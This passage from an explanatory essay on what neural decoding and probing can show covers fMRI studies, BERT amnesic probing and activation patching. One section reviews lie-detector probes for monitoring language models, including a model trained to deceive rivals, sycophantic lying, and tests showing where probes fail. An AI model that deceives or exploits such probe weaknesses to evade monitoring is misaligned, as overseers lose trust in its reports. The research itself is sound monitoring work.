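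A better defence is that the dictum promises only strong evidence, so a few counterexamples can't refute it. We can make this precise with Bayes' rule. Let $R$ stand for "this region represents the property" and $D$ for "a decoder succeeds here". Then

$$\frac{P(R\mid D)}{P(\text{not }R\mid D)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not }R)}\times\frac{P(D\mid R)}{P(D\mid\text{not }R)}.$$

Successful decoding is strong evidence that a region represents a property if decoders succeed much more often in regions that represent it than in regions that don't. Suppose they succeed in 90% of the regions that represent the property. If they also succeed in 5% of the regions that don't, a success multiplies the odds that a region represents the property by 18. If they succeed in 60% of those regions, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Nobody has measured the real rates, but there are reasons to worry that decoders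 often succeed where the property isn't represented. Weiskopf's *What Decoding Can't Do* cites a study that decoded reinforcement from 30% of all voxels, spread over almost every major division of the brain. Perhaps all those places represent reinforcement, but it seems at least as likely that reinforcement is easy to decode even from places that don't represent it.

### Predictions from fluid-filled cavities

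Successful decoding may not even reveal information in neural activity, because a scan also records other things. In 2006 a competition in Pittsburgh asked teams to predict, from brain scans, how people had perceived segments of a film, including the objects, places, sounds and emotions in them. Hebart and Baker recount that the winners were data scientists who admitted to knowing little about the brain. Many of the voxels their decoder relied on were in the ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities, or in other places that mostly register bodily noise.

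Hebart and Baker suspect that these voxels reflected head movement and changes in physiological noise. If viewers held their breath during tense scenes, for instance, a decoder could predict tension from breathing. Alternatively, these voxels may have helped to cancel noise in others, like the voxel without a signal in the earlier example. In that case, the information came from neurons, and the ventricles only made it easier to decode. We can't tell from a map of the decoder's voxels which explanation is right.

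Hebart and Baker distinguish decoding for prediction from decoding for interpretation. A doctor forecasting the course of a disease can use head movement if it predicts well in new patients, but someone studying brain function has to treat head movement as a confound. Weiskopf similarly points out that a brain pattern can reliably indicate a mental process without being part of the mechanism behind it.

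Artificial networks don't have this particular problem. Every activation a researcher copies from memory is part of the network's activity, so a probe that works on new inputs shows that this activity carries the information.

### Line orientation in the primary visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, should be the easiest case for the dictum. Its neurons respond to lines of particular orientations, and neurons that prefer the same orientation sit together in narrow columns (de Lange and Ekman, 2018, *Framing orientation selectivity*). Electrode recordings have established that V1 represents orientation. In 2005, Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong decoded the orientation of striped patterns from scans of V1 with voxels three millimetres across. Their success is puzzling because the columns form a pattern finer than a millimetre, so each voxel covers columns for every orientation, and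 their preferences should nearly cancel.

Researchers have proposed three explanations. The first is uneven sampling: each voxel contains slightly more of some columns than of others, and the decoder adds up many of these small imbalances. The second is that V1 responds a little more strongly to lines that point towards the centre of gaze. Left-tilting stripes point roughly towards the centre in the upper left and lower right of the picture, so they excite the matching parts of V1 more, and a decoder only has to compare large regions. The third is an effect at the edge of the picture, called vignetting. Experimenters usually show stripes through a window, and the contrast at its border depends on whether the stripes run along the border or into it, so responses near the border vary with the orientation of the stripes.

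Spirals can remove the effect of the preference for lines that point towards the centre. Two spirals can cross at right angles everywhere while each stays at 45 degrees to the line from the centre, so the preference favours neither. *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* (2017) uses this approach and argues that scans are sensitive to fine-grained patterns.

Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, reached a different conclusion by changing the size of the voxels. Smaller voxels mix fewer columns, so any signal from columns should grow, while an edge effect should stay the same because neighbouring neurons respond to the same part of the edge. Shrinking the voxels from 2 millimetres to 0.9 made no difference, and neither resolution gave evidence of a signal from columns. Roth and colleagues concluded that vignetting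 is the main source of orientation information in scans with voxels of a millimetre or more.

Vignetting can't be the whole explanation, since other groups have decoded orientation away from the edge. *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* (2022) used photographs instead of stripes and modelled the orientations and fineness of detail in each one. It still found reliable differences in orientation preference, but on a coarse scale. On current evidence, decoding from ordinary scans probably relies mainly on coarse patterns, which come partly from real preferences and partly from edge effects. Researchers still dispute whether such scans pick up anything from the columns. Those trying to read columns have moved to stronger scanners. *Decoding of columnar-level organization across cortical depth* (2026), for example, used a 7-tesla machine to study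 columns about a millimetre wide that each favour one eye.

If the edge explanation is correct, the dictum gives the right answer in V1 for the wrong reason. A decoder could read orientation even if every voxel contained neurons for all orientations in equal numbers, so its success would not be evidence about the columns that code orientation. We know that V1 codes orientation only because of decades of electrode work there, and most regions that people decode have no such record to check against.

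### Motion in the wrong area

Decoding can mislead even if we look only at the region where it works best, as Ritchie and colleagues argue using the example of motion. The area V5/MT+ specialises in motion, and most of its neurons respond to particular directions. In V1, fewer than half of the neurons are sensitive to motion, and there are no columns for direction. Yet Kiley Seymour and colleagues reported in 2009 that a decoder identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+.

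Ranking areas by decoding accuracy would misidentify where the brain represents motion. Later work suggests that this is because directional responses in V1 and its neighbours have a bias that V5/MT+ lacks, which gives a decoder an additional signal to use. Seymour and colleagues avoided strong conclusions because the two areas may be organised differently. As in the monkey face patches, accuracy depends on how neurons are arranged within voxels as well as on what they respond to.

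### Binary numbers and decimal digits

Some researchers run the analysis in the opposite direction. They describe each item by a list of features, fit a model that predicts brain activity from those features, and test it on new items. If the model predicts well, they may conclude too readily that the brain uses the same features.

Suppose a brain region stores numbers in binary, using 17 voxels that are each either on or off. A researcher who believes it stores decimal digits describes every number from 0 to 99,999 by its five digits. Using 90% of the numbers, the researcher fits a weighted sum of those digits to each voxel. The model then predicts the voxel pattern for each remaining number. In a simulation, the true pattern was on average closer to the prediction than 70% of the alternatives were, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

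The decimal digits partly predict the voxels because both codes describe the same numbers, even though nothing in the region uses decimal digits. The voxel for the largest binary digit, which stands for 65,536, is off for every number whose first decimal digit is 0 to 5 and on for every number that starts with 7, 8 or 9, so the first decimal digit predicts it well. The voxel for the smallest binary digit shows whether the number is odd. The last decimal digit determines this completely, but a weighted sum captures it poorly because odd and even digits alternate.

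The remedy is to compare how well different descriptions predict the voxels. Here, a model based on binary digits would predict them perfectly and outperform the decimal model. In a real brain, however, the best description found is only known to be better than the alternatives that researchers thought to test.

### Decoding from the input layer

The most extreme counterexample comes from the input of a system. Suppose a simple probe $p$ can recognise lions from the tenth layer of an image recogniser. The activity in that layer is some function $g$ of the pixels, so $x_{10} = g(x_0)$. A more complicated probe can therefore recognise lions from the pixels with exactly the same accuracy:

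$$p(x_{10}) = p(g(x_0)).$$

A probe with no limit on its complexity can recover from a network's input whatever any later layer holds. For example, it can recover the contents of the tenth layer by containing a copy of the first ten layers. Its score therefore doesn't show what each layer contributes. Ivanova and colleagues note that neuroscientists call this "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from activity in the eye, but nobody concludes that the eye recognises objects.

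Linear probes avoid the problem, which is why Alain and Bengio's probes did better at deeper layers. They are also better justified in networks than in brains. No neuron takes voxels as input, but a probe receives the same activations as the next layer, which begins by computing weighted sums of them. A successful linear probe therefore shows that one artificial neuron in the next layer could compute the same score, though not that any neuron there does.

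### A property that the task cannot use

Researchers can test this gap by training a network on a task for which some property is useless and then probing for that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, used a task in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or neither. In one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help the network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs.

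Ravichander and colleagues then trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences. For one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.9% when the network had ordinary training and 82.8% when it had been trained on the past tense alone, where chance was 50%. They repeated the experiment with singular and plural subjects and objects, using four types of network. In all twelve comparisons, the two scores differed by no more than three percentage points.

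Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which are lists of numbers for each word that an earlier training process had produced from large amounts of text. When the same type of network started with random vectors, probes scored only 61.4% for tense. So a probe's success may reflect what a network inherited rather than what it learned for its task. Even with random vectors, though, the scores stayed above chance, and they were again about the same whether or not the training data made the property useless.

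In a simpler experiment, Ravichander and colleagues had a network decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted a c at random into half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but probes could still detect it well above chance. This happens because the network has to process the whole string, and training does nothing to remove information that does no harm. Smaller networks, which had less spare capacity, kept less information about the c.

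These experiments show that a probe can score highly on a property that is useless for the task, but they don't show that ordinary networks ignore tense. Ravichander and colleagues also suggest that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. That may be true for networks, whose activations can be recorded without blurring, but interference between superposed features can also make a linear probe fail. Negative results from brain scans are even weaker evidence because scans blur the recording.

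### A probe for truth

The difference between decodable and represented information matters in practice for probes for truth and lying, because developers would like to use them to monitor language models. Lennart Bürger, whose team decoded truth from Llama-3-8B, has since helped to test whether such probes follow truth. That work, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), examined eight published probes for truth, lying or deception, including a version of Bürger's.

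Researchers had three models answer yes-or-no questions, first as a normal assistant and then as a character who denies basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The assistant's answers were true and the character's were false, so in the plain version of the test, a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction to play a character. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same role-play instruction.

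Another test put truth in conflict with following instructions. The model receives a sum, such as 7 + 6, and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is true but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is false but follows it.

The table shows results for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each number is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false answer above every true one.

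| Training data for the probe | Role-play, separate instructions | Role-play, same instruction | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Chat statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Bürger's kind of probe did poorly in chats until its training statements were put into chat format, so even a change of setting affects performance. It then did well on role-play. But when following an instruction meant giving a false answer, the probe scored that answer above the true one about nine times in ten. The "Did you lie?" probe seemed just as good at first, but it fell below chance when both answers followed the same instruction.

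The last row is a new probe whose training data include questions that the model is told to answer wrongly, so that truth and obedience no longer go together. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data for that purpose. The role-play score is better evidence, since the training data contained no role-play characters. But passing these tests doesn't prove that a probe tracks truth. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two similar ones almost perfectly, yet scored 0.171 on role-play under a shared instruction, so something other than obedience must have caused its errors there.

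### When two labels are the same label

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows why no amount of ordinary training data can fix this. In a simple game, a prompt gives a language model a secret value of 0 or 1. The model should report it correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the answer that the task prescribes are always the same. A probe trained on those trials to detect the truth is therefore the same probe, with the same weights, as one trained to detect the prescribed answer. With a rival, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's scores as a detector of each must satisfy

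$$A_{\text{truth}} + A_{\text{prescribed}} = 1,$$

where $A$ is the same measure as in the table.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave false answers to every rival in the test. A probe trained only on allies scored 0.006 as a truth detector with rivals, but a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The mixed training set was about twice as large, so separating the labels may not explain the whole gain. The prompt also states the secret value, and the probe may only be detecting a copy of it.

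A related mistake is to train a new probe for each condition and compare the scores. When another model was given one variant of the instructions, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 on trials with rivals, while a probe trained on the standard instructions scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both probes had scored perfectly on trials with allies. The activations were identical, so the difference came from the probes.

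### One direction for truth or many

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes scored around 0.55, barely better than guessing, on sycophantic lying, in which a model gives up its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A single probe trained on all the data sets together did well on all of them.

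Ying and colleagues explain these results by how closely two probes' weights agree. The plain angle between the weights accounted for 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred. A measure that takes the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data into account explained 98%:

$$\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}}.$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same test data, so we would expect it to be closely linked to transfer. The angle between two probes can be misleading, because they can point in very different directions and still give almost the same scores if the activity hardly varies along the dimensions in which they differ.

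Ying and colleagues define a "truth direction" as any direction from which a probe can read truth, and they conclude that models contain truth directions of every degree of generality. That is right under their definition, but it doesn't show that a model has one general feature for truth. They acknowledge that the general direction might be a blend of several narrower ones, and when they pushed a model's activity along it, the model's answers became slightly worse. The difference may not matter to someone who wants to monitor a model for lies, as long as the probe's training data cover the lies that matter. The sycophancy result suggests that a new kind of lie can fall outside that data.

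### Choosing a probe to suit the question

Ivanova and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about probes comes from vague research questions. They recommend settling the question first, then choosing the probe's direction and expressive power. Direction is whether the probe predicts properties from activity (a decoder) or activity from properties (an encoder). Expressive power is how complicated a relationship the probe can fit.

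| Question | Direction | Expressive power |
|---|---|---|
| Can we predict the property from the activity at all? | Decoder | No limit |
| Which of two sets of properties fits the activity better? | Encoder | No strict limit, but the sets must be comparable |
| Where should an intervention aim? | Either | No limit in principle |
| Could later parts of the system use the property? | Decoder | Only what those parts can compute |
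| How does the system arrange the property? | Either | As simple as the hypothesis being tested |

The choice of direction matters because a decoder can succeed with a property that barely affects the activity. Suppose a layer has 500 neurons with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and a property shifts each neuron's average by 0.2. The property explains only about 1% of the variance in each neuron, but the squared separation from the earlier formula is 500 × 0.04 = 20, so a decoder can be 99% accurate. An encoder would show how little of the activity the property explains. But encoders can mislead too. As in the decimal digits example, a more detailed set of features will usually predict the activity better, whether or not the system uses those features.

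Linear probes are the usual choice, but they answer the question about later use only if later parts of the system read activity linearly. Ivanova and colleagues point out that these parts often don't. The branches of biological neurons can perform nonlinear computations, and most layers of language models do. A linear probe can therefore miss information that the system can use, in addition to finding information that it never uses. An alternative is to measure how complicated a probe must be to extract the property, which gives a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no answer.

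### How much decoding is worth

In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard are more sceptical than Ritchie and colleagues. They imagine a neuroscientist who decodes living from non-living things and dies before publishing. A colleague finds the scans and pictures but not the labels. By coincidence, all the living things are small and all the others large, so the colleague decodes size from the same scans equally well. The scans alone can't show whether the patterns represent life, size, both or neither.

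Gessell and colleagues agree that the best option in practice is to run another experiment with large animals and small objects, but they argue that there might always be some further property that varies with the label. They compare this to a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. More observations can rule out "white" or "food" as translations, but not "undetached rabbit parts".

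They also object that representations can be wrong, but decoding offers no way to identify such errors. Suppose a decoder classifies the pattern for a cow with those for large, non-living things. Someone who thinks the pattern represents whether something is alive will say the brain mistook the cow for something non-living. Someone who thinks it represents size will say the brain correctly registered a large animal. Or the decoder itself may have made a mistake.

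When some neuroscientists say that a pattern of brain activity represents something, they mean only that the pattern reliably varies with that thing. Gessell and colleagues think that decoding is weak evidence even for this. A decoder trained to separate cats from dogs uses whatever distinguishes them, such as aloofness, and not what they share. It may label a friendly-looking teddy bear a dog with high confidence, yet give an uncertain answer for a rabbit, even though a rabbit resembles both animals far more than a teddy bear does. An uncertain answer can mean that a new item is like both categories or like neither. Adding a neutral third category helps, but researchers then have to work out what separates that category from the others.

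The teddy bear example is a good reason not to assume that the brain represents whatever a decoder can extract. The argument about further properties is weaker than it seems, because it applies to nearly any measurement. Gessell and colleagues accept that most of their challenges extend to other imaging methods. They single out pattern analysis because its advocates promised that it could reveal what the brain represents, but they still consider it one useful tool among others.

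By the odds formula, decoding is good evidence of representation to the extent that the decoder would have failed if the rival explanations were true. Testing on new examples of the same kind rarely provides such evidence, because the rival explanations usually predict success there too. Testing on spirals is better, because a decoder that relied on a preference for lines pointing to the centre would fail. Placing a true and a false answer after the same instruction is also a better test. Each such test rules out one way a decoder could succeed without the representation, which makes the formula's denominator smaller.

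Ritchie and colleagues also accept decoding as evidence when other findings support the same conclusion. Most of the evidence that V1 represents orientation comes from electrode recordings, and decoding adds a little. A truth probe on a new language model has no such independent support, so nearly all the evidence has to come from the tests. Even passing all of them would show only what information the activity carries. Gessell and colleagues expect that researchers will have to intervene on the activity to show that the system uses that information.

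## Tests of whether information is used

A pattern of activity may carry information about a property in a form that later stages cannot read, and later stages may ignore information that they could read. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the many meanings of "representation" by these distinctions. Claims that information is present, that later stages can read it, and that they use it each need separate evidence.

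| Claim about the information | Evidence that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Any decoder beats chance on new data | Whether the system could read it |
| Usable | A decoder no more powerful than the next stage succeeds | Whether the next stage reads it |
| Used | Changing it changes later activity or behaviour as its supposed content predicts | Whether another property predicts the same changes |

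The eye's output contains information about an object's identity, but not yet in a usable form. The texture of a maze's walls may be easy to decode from a rat's brain even though the rat ignores it while looking for food. In 2007, Kriegeskorte described decoding as reading out "representational content", but Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, write more cautiously that later neurons "might" use what a decoder finds.

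Evidence that information is used also helps to identify errors, which decoding does not do, according to Gessell and colleagues. Someone wearing prism glasses may reach to the left of a cup although their visual system still carries enough information to locate it. A decoder trained on that person's brain activity would find the right position, and only the misplaced reach would reveal the error. But showing that the brain uses a pattern of activity does not establish what the activity represents. Researchers have long known that a frog's midbrain responds to moving dark spots and controls how the frog catches prey, yet they still disagree about what that activity represents, according to Baker and colleagues.

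### Patterns on correct and incorrect trials

If the brain relies on a pattern to answer a question, the pattern should tend to be weaker when the answer is wrong. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, looked for this difference in the human retinotopic cortex, a set of visual areas that each map the visual field, and the lateral occipital cortex, which responds to object shape. Patterns in both contained information about an object's category, but only in the lateral occipital cortex were they stronger on correct trials than on incorrect ones. They concluded that the brain reads out only some patterns.

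This is better evidence than decoding alone, because a pattern unrelated to the task would not be expected to weaken when the person makes a mistake. The connection may still be indirect, since a lapse of attention could weaken the pattern in the lateral occipital cortex and separately cause the wrong answer. The retinotopic result rules out a lapse that weakens the patterns in every visual area equally, but attention tends to affect later areas more than earlier ones.

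The retinotopic result is also only weak evidence that the brain ignores those patterns. If the early pattern is equally good on every trial and mistakes arise in later processing, the comparison will find no difference, even if the person could not do the task without that information.

Researchers still compare decoding on correct and incorrect trials, now often with recordings fast enough to show when the difference arises. *Fast Feature- and Category-Related Parafoveal Previewing Support Free Visual Exploration* found that a decoder's accuracy in reading a picture's colour differed between correct and incorrect trials from 65 to 80 milliseconds and again from 90 to 145 milliseconds.

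### Distance from the boundary

In the earlier example with faces and houses, scans with scores of 1.4 and 0.1 both count as faces, but the second is much closer to the boundary. A scan's distance from the boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by the length of the weight vector, $|s|/\lVert w\rVert$.

Ritchie and Carlson (2016), in *Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics*, connect a pattern's distance from the decoder's boundary to signal detection theory, a standard model of how people make decisions from uncertain evidence. People take longer to decide when evidence is near the boundary, because it is ambiguous. If the brain divides its activity roughly where the decoder does, people should respond faster to pictures whose patterns are further from the boundary.

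In a 2014 experiment that Ritchie and Carlson describe, a decoder learned to separate animate from inanimate things using scans of people viewing 92 pictures. The scans were of the inferior temporal cortex, where the brain processes objects. A different group of people then judged as fast as they could whether each picture showed something animate. They were faster for pictures whose brain activity lay further from the decoder's boundary between the two categories.

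Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson (2015), in *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization*, repeated the test with magnetic recordings, which follow brain activity in steps of 20 milliseconds. Each of their 24 pictures had a letter on top. In some blocks the volunteers judged the picture, and in others they judged whether the letter was a vowel. Distances from the animacy boundary measured while people were judging letters predicted how quickly they judged the pictures in the other blocks, so the relevant activity does not depend on preparing to answer a question about animacy. General alertness does not explain this result, because distances from the boundary did not predict how quickly people judged the letters. However, the correlation disappeared between 160 and 180 milliseconds, in the middle of the period when decoding worked best, and it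 came mostly from the animate pictures.

The method separates decodable from behaviourally relevant information more sharply when applied across the brain. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, trained a decoder on the small neighbourhood around every voxel. In one data set, they could decode animacy at 11,745 voxels, but distances predicted reaction times to animate things at only 6,410 of those voxels, and to inanimate things at none. They could distinguish humans from animals at 4,863 voxels, but distances predicted reaction times for neither category at any of them. Some of these failures may come from a lack of data, because the human-animal comparison uses only the animate pictures.

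Grootswagers and colleagues say explicitly that a correlation with reaction time does not imply a causal link. To see why, suppose that pictures differ in clarity, $c$, and that a region's distance from the boundary is $D = c + e_1$. A different region controls the response, and reaction time is $T = -c + e_2$ plus a constant. If $c$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent and each have a variance of 1, then

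$$\mathrm{corr}(D,T) = \frac{-\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = -0.5.$$

A region that contributes nothing to the response could still produce this result. The 2014 experiment is especially open to this explanation because its scans and reaction times came from different people, so only properties of the pictures could have linked them.

### Electric current in face-selective cortex

Researchers have to change the activity themselves to rule out a common cause. In *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) trained two macaques to judge whether a noisy picture showed a face. The picture appeared for 54 milliseconds, and the monkey then answered by looking at one of two targets. On some trials, the researchers activated a small cluster of neurons around the tip of an electrode by passing a weak current through it for 50 milliseconds.

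The researchers stimulated 31 sites where neurons responded clearly more to faces and 55 sites where they did not. Stimulation made the monkeys choose "face" significantly more often at 19 of the 31 face-selective sites. It did so at only one of the other 55, and that site had just missed the cutoff for face selectivity. Stimulation did not push the monkeys towards "not a face" at any site. The effect was larger at more selective sites (a correlation of 0.64) when the current came 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture, but there was no such correlation when it came in the first 50 milliseconds, before visual signals normally reach this area. The monkeys lost juice by giving wrong answers, so they had no incentive to follow the current.

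The result is strong because the current's effect was in the expected direction and also depended on how selective the neurons were for faces. If the current had merely distracted the monkeys, that selectivity should not have mattered.

Stimulation results can still be misleading. Kumar, Mergan and Vogels (2022), in *It is not just the category*, stimulated a patch of monkey cortex that responds to bodies, expecting to change only judgements about bodies. The current also changed how the monkeys distinguished faces from objects and, in the one monkey trained on them, houses from objects. Its effect depended on where the answer targets were. In the 2006 experiment by Afraz and colleagues, "face" was always on the left, but a simple pull of the gaze towards the side opposite the electrode would not explain the result. They stimulated the left half of the brain in one monkey and the right half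 in the other, so such a pull would have given the two monkeys opposite biases.

Neurons that affect how an animal sees faces can also affect how it sees other objects. In *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, stimulating monkeys' face patches strongly distorted how they saw faces, but it also affected how they saw apples and cartoon houses. A site can also respond selectively to faces even though stimulating it has no noticeable effect on perception. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* describes a patient with electrodes at three face-selective sites. Stimulating one of them changed faces as he looked at them, so that one eye "became someone else's". Stimulating the other two, a centimetre away, did nothing that he noticed, although a decoder could probably have detected faces from all three.

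### How to change one direction in a network

In an artificial network, a researcher can change the activity along a single direction without changing anything else in the layer. Let $y$ be a layer's activation vector for some input and $v$ a direction of length 1 that is supposed to carry a feature. The product $v\cdot y$ is the input's position along that direction. Researchers commonly intervene in three ways.

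To remove the feature, the researcher computes the average position $m$ over many inputs and moves every input to it:

$$y' = y - (v\cdot y - m)\,v.$$

The later layers then run as usual on $y'$. If the network's answers get worse, and removing random directions worsens them much less, the later layers used something that varied along $v$.

To swap the feature between two inputs, the researcher first runs the network on a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its activation vector, $y_A$. The next step is to run the network on "The Colosseum is in", stop at the same layer, and replace that sentence's position along $v$ with the stored one:

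$$y_B' = y_B + (v\cdot y_A - v\cdot y_B)\,v.$$

If the network now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", changing the activation along $v$ is enough to change the answer. Researchers call this intervention subspace activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that the older form, activation patching, replaces a component's whole output.

Steering adds the feature by computing $y' = y + \alpha v$, where the researcher chooses the strength $\alpha$. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by holding their Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the later layers respond to the direction in a way that fits its label. It is weaker evidence about normal operation, because the latent never gets that high on its own. Swapping at least uses a position along $v$ that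 the network produced for a real input.

### Removing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a language model uses the grammatical information that probes find in it. They removed this information from BERT, a Google model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and checked how well it could still predict words. To remove information about a property, they trained linear probes for it, projected out the directions the probes used, and trained new probes on what remained, continuing until no probe did appreciably better than always giving the most common answer.

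The table gives their results when BERT's input included the word it had to predict. With that input, BERT predicted the word correctly about 94% of the time. The last column is a control in which they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
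| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read where phrases start and end far better than chance, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but phrase boundaries are a clear case where a good probe score did not mean the information was used.

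Even that case depends on whether the word is hidden. When Elazar and colleagues hid it, as in most of BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before they removed anything. Removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. The model may make a little use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess the word.

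The result for grammatical relations has a more serious problem, because removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activation vectors destroys nearly everything. Removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage, and exactly as much when the word was hidden. Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its last step. Accuracy then matched or exceeded the original for four of the properties and came close for detailed parts of speech, but it recovered to only 73.8% for grammatical relations.

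The method needs so many directions partly because it removes the directions that are best for reading a property, rather than those along which the property changes the activity. In the earlier example of a voxel that carries no signal, the best decoder has weights of 1 and −0.8, but faces and houses differ only in the first voxel. Projecting out the decoder's direction still lets a new decoder tell faces from houses with 59% accuracy. Projecting out the new decoder's direction too leaves no activity. Projecting out the difference between the average responses to faces and houses, (1, 0), reduces every linear decoder to chance in one step and leaves the second voxel untouched.

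In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the experiment with two methods based on class averages. To remove grammatical relations, these methods removed 41 directions, while the original method removed 779 in their rerun. The original method failed the random control for two of the three properties they tested. BERT got 8.7% of words right after the original method removed grammatical relations, but only 4.7% after the same number of random directions were removed.

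The newer methods passed the control every time. Removing grammatical relations left accuracy at 79.5% with one method and 86.8% with the other, while random removal left it at about 94%. So BERT seems to use this information, but the loss is between 7 and 15 percentage points, compared with the 87 that Elazar and colleagues measured. With the newer methods, removing detailed parts of speech causes the largest loss, 23 to 29 points. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed broad parts of speech, predictions worsened most for words like "the" and "and" and did not worsen for verbs.

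All of these methods remove only what a linear decoder can read. Later layers can compute nonlinear functions, so a property might survive the removal in a form they can still use. A drop in performance larger than the control's is therefore stronger evidence that the network uses the property than an unchanged score is that it doesn't.

### A swap with a misleading result

Swapping has a different weakness. It can change the network's answer through neurons that normally play no part in producing the answer, an effect that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls an interpretability illusion.

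Suppose neuron 1 is 1 for landmarks in Paris and −1 for landmarks in Rome, but no later neuron uses it. Neuron 2 is 0 for all landmarks, but the later layers would respond if it changed. The network gets the city by another route, which contributes −0.5 for the Colosseum. The final score is that route's contribution plus the value of neuron 2, and a negative score means "Rome".

Suppose a researcher searches for a direction along which swapping positions changes the answer, and finds the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The Eiffel Tower's vector is (1, 0) and the Colosseum's is (−1, 0), so their positions along $v$ are 0.71 and −0.71. Giving the Colosseum the Eiffel Tower's position adds 1.41 times $v$, or (1, 1), to its vector. The vector becomes (0, 1), the score rises to 0.5, and the network answers "Paris". The researcher would conclude that this direction carries the city, although neither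 neuron normally affects the answer.

A full swap of both neurons exposes the mistake, because it gives (1, 0), the score stays at −0.5, and the answer is still "Rome". Researchers should be suspicious when a partial swap has a larger effect than a full one.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that most researchers would find reasonable. They attributed the practical examples to how the directions had been trained and tested. They have a point about the definition. If a network spreads a feature over many neurons, the later layers will usually ignore part of it, so an unread part doesn't by itself indicate an error. The problem in the example is that the part the later layers do read never varies on real inputs. A researcher can check this by measuring how much each part varies before doing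 any swaps.

### Backup routes

A network may also contain more than one route to the same answer. Suppose that two components each output 1 when a feature is present, and a later neuron takes the larger of the two values. Setting either component to 0 changes nothing, but setting both to 0 eliminates the response. A researcher who tests them only one at a time will therefore wrongly conclude that the network uses neither.

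In the indirect object identification task, GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Researchers found in 2022 that certain components copy the name "Mary" to the output. When they disabled these components, others that had contributed little took over much of the copying.

When components are redundant, removal experiments underestimate how much a network normally relies on each one. Removing components in pairs helps, but 100 components form 4,950 pairs, and the test still fails if a third component can replace both. Adding or swapping a feature is less affected by redundancy, because a backup that copies the original value may not cancel the new one.

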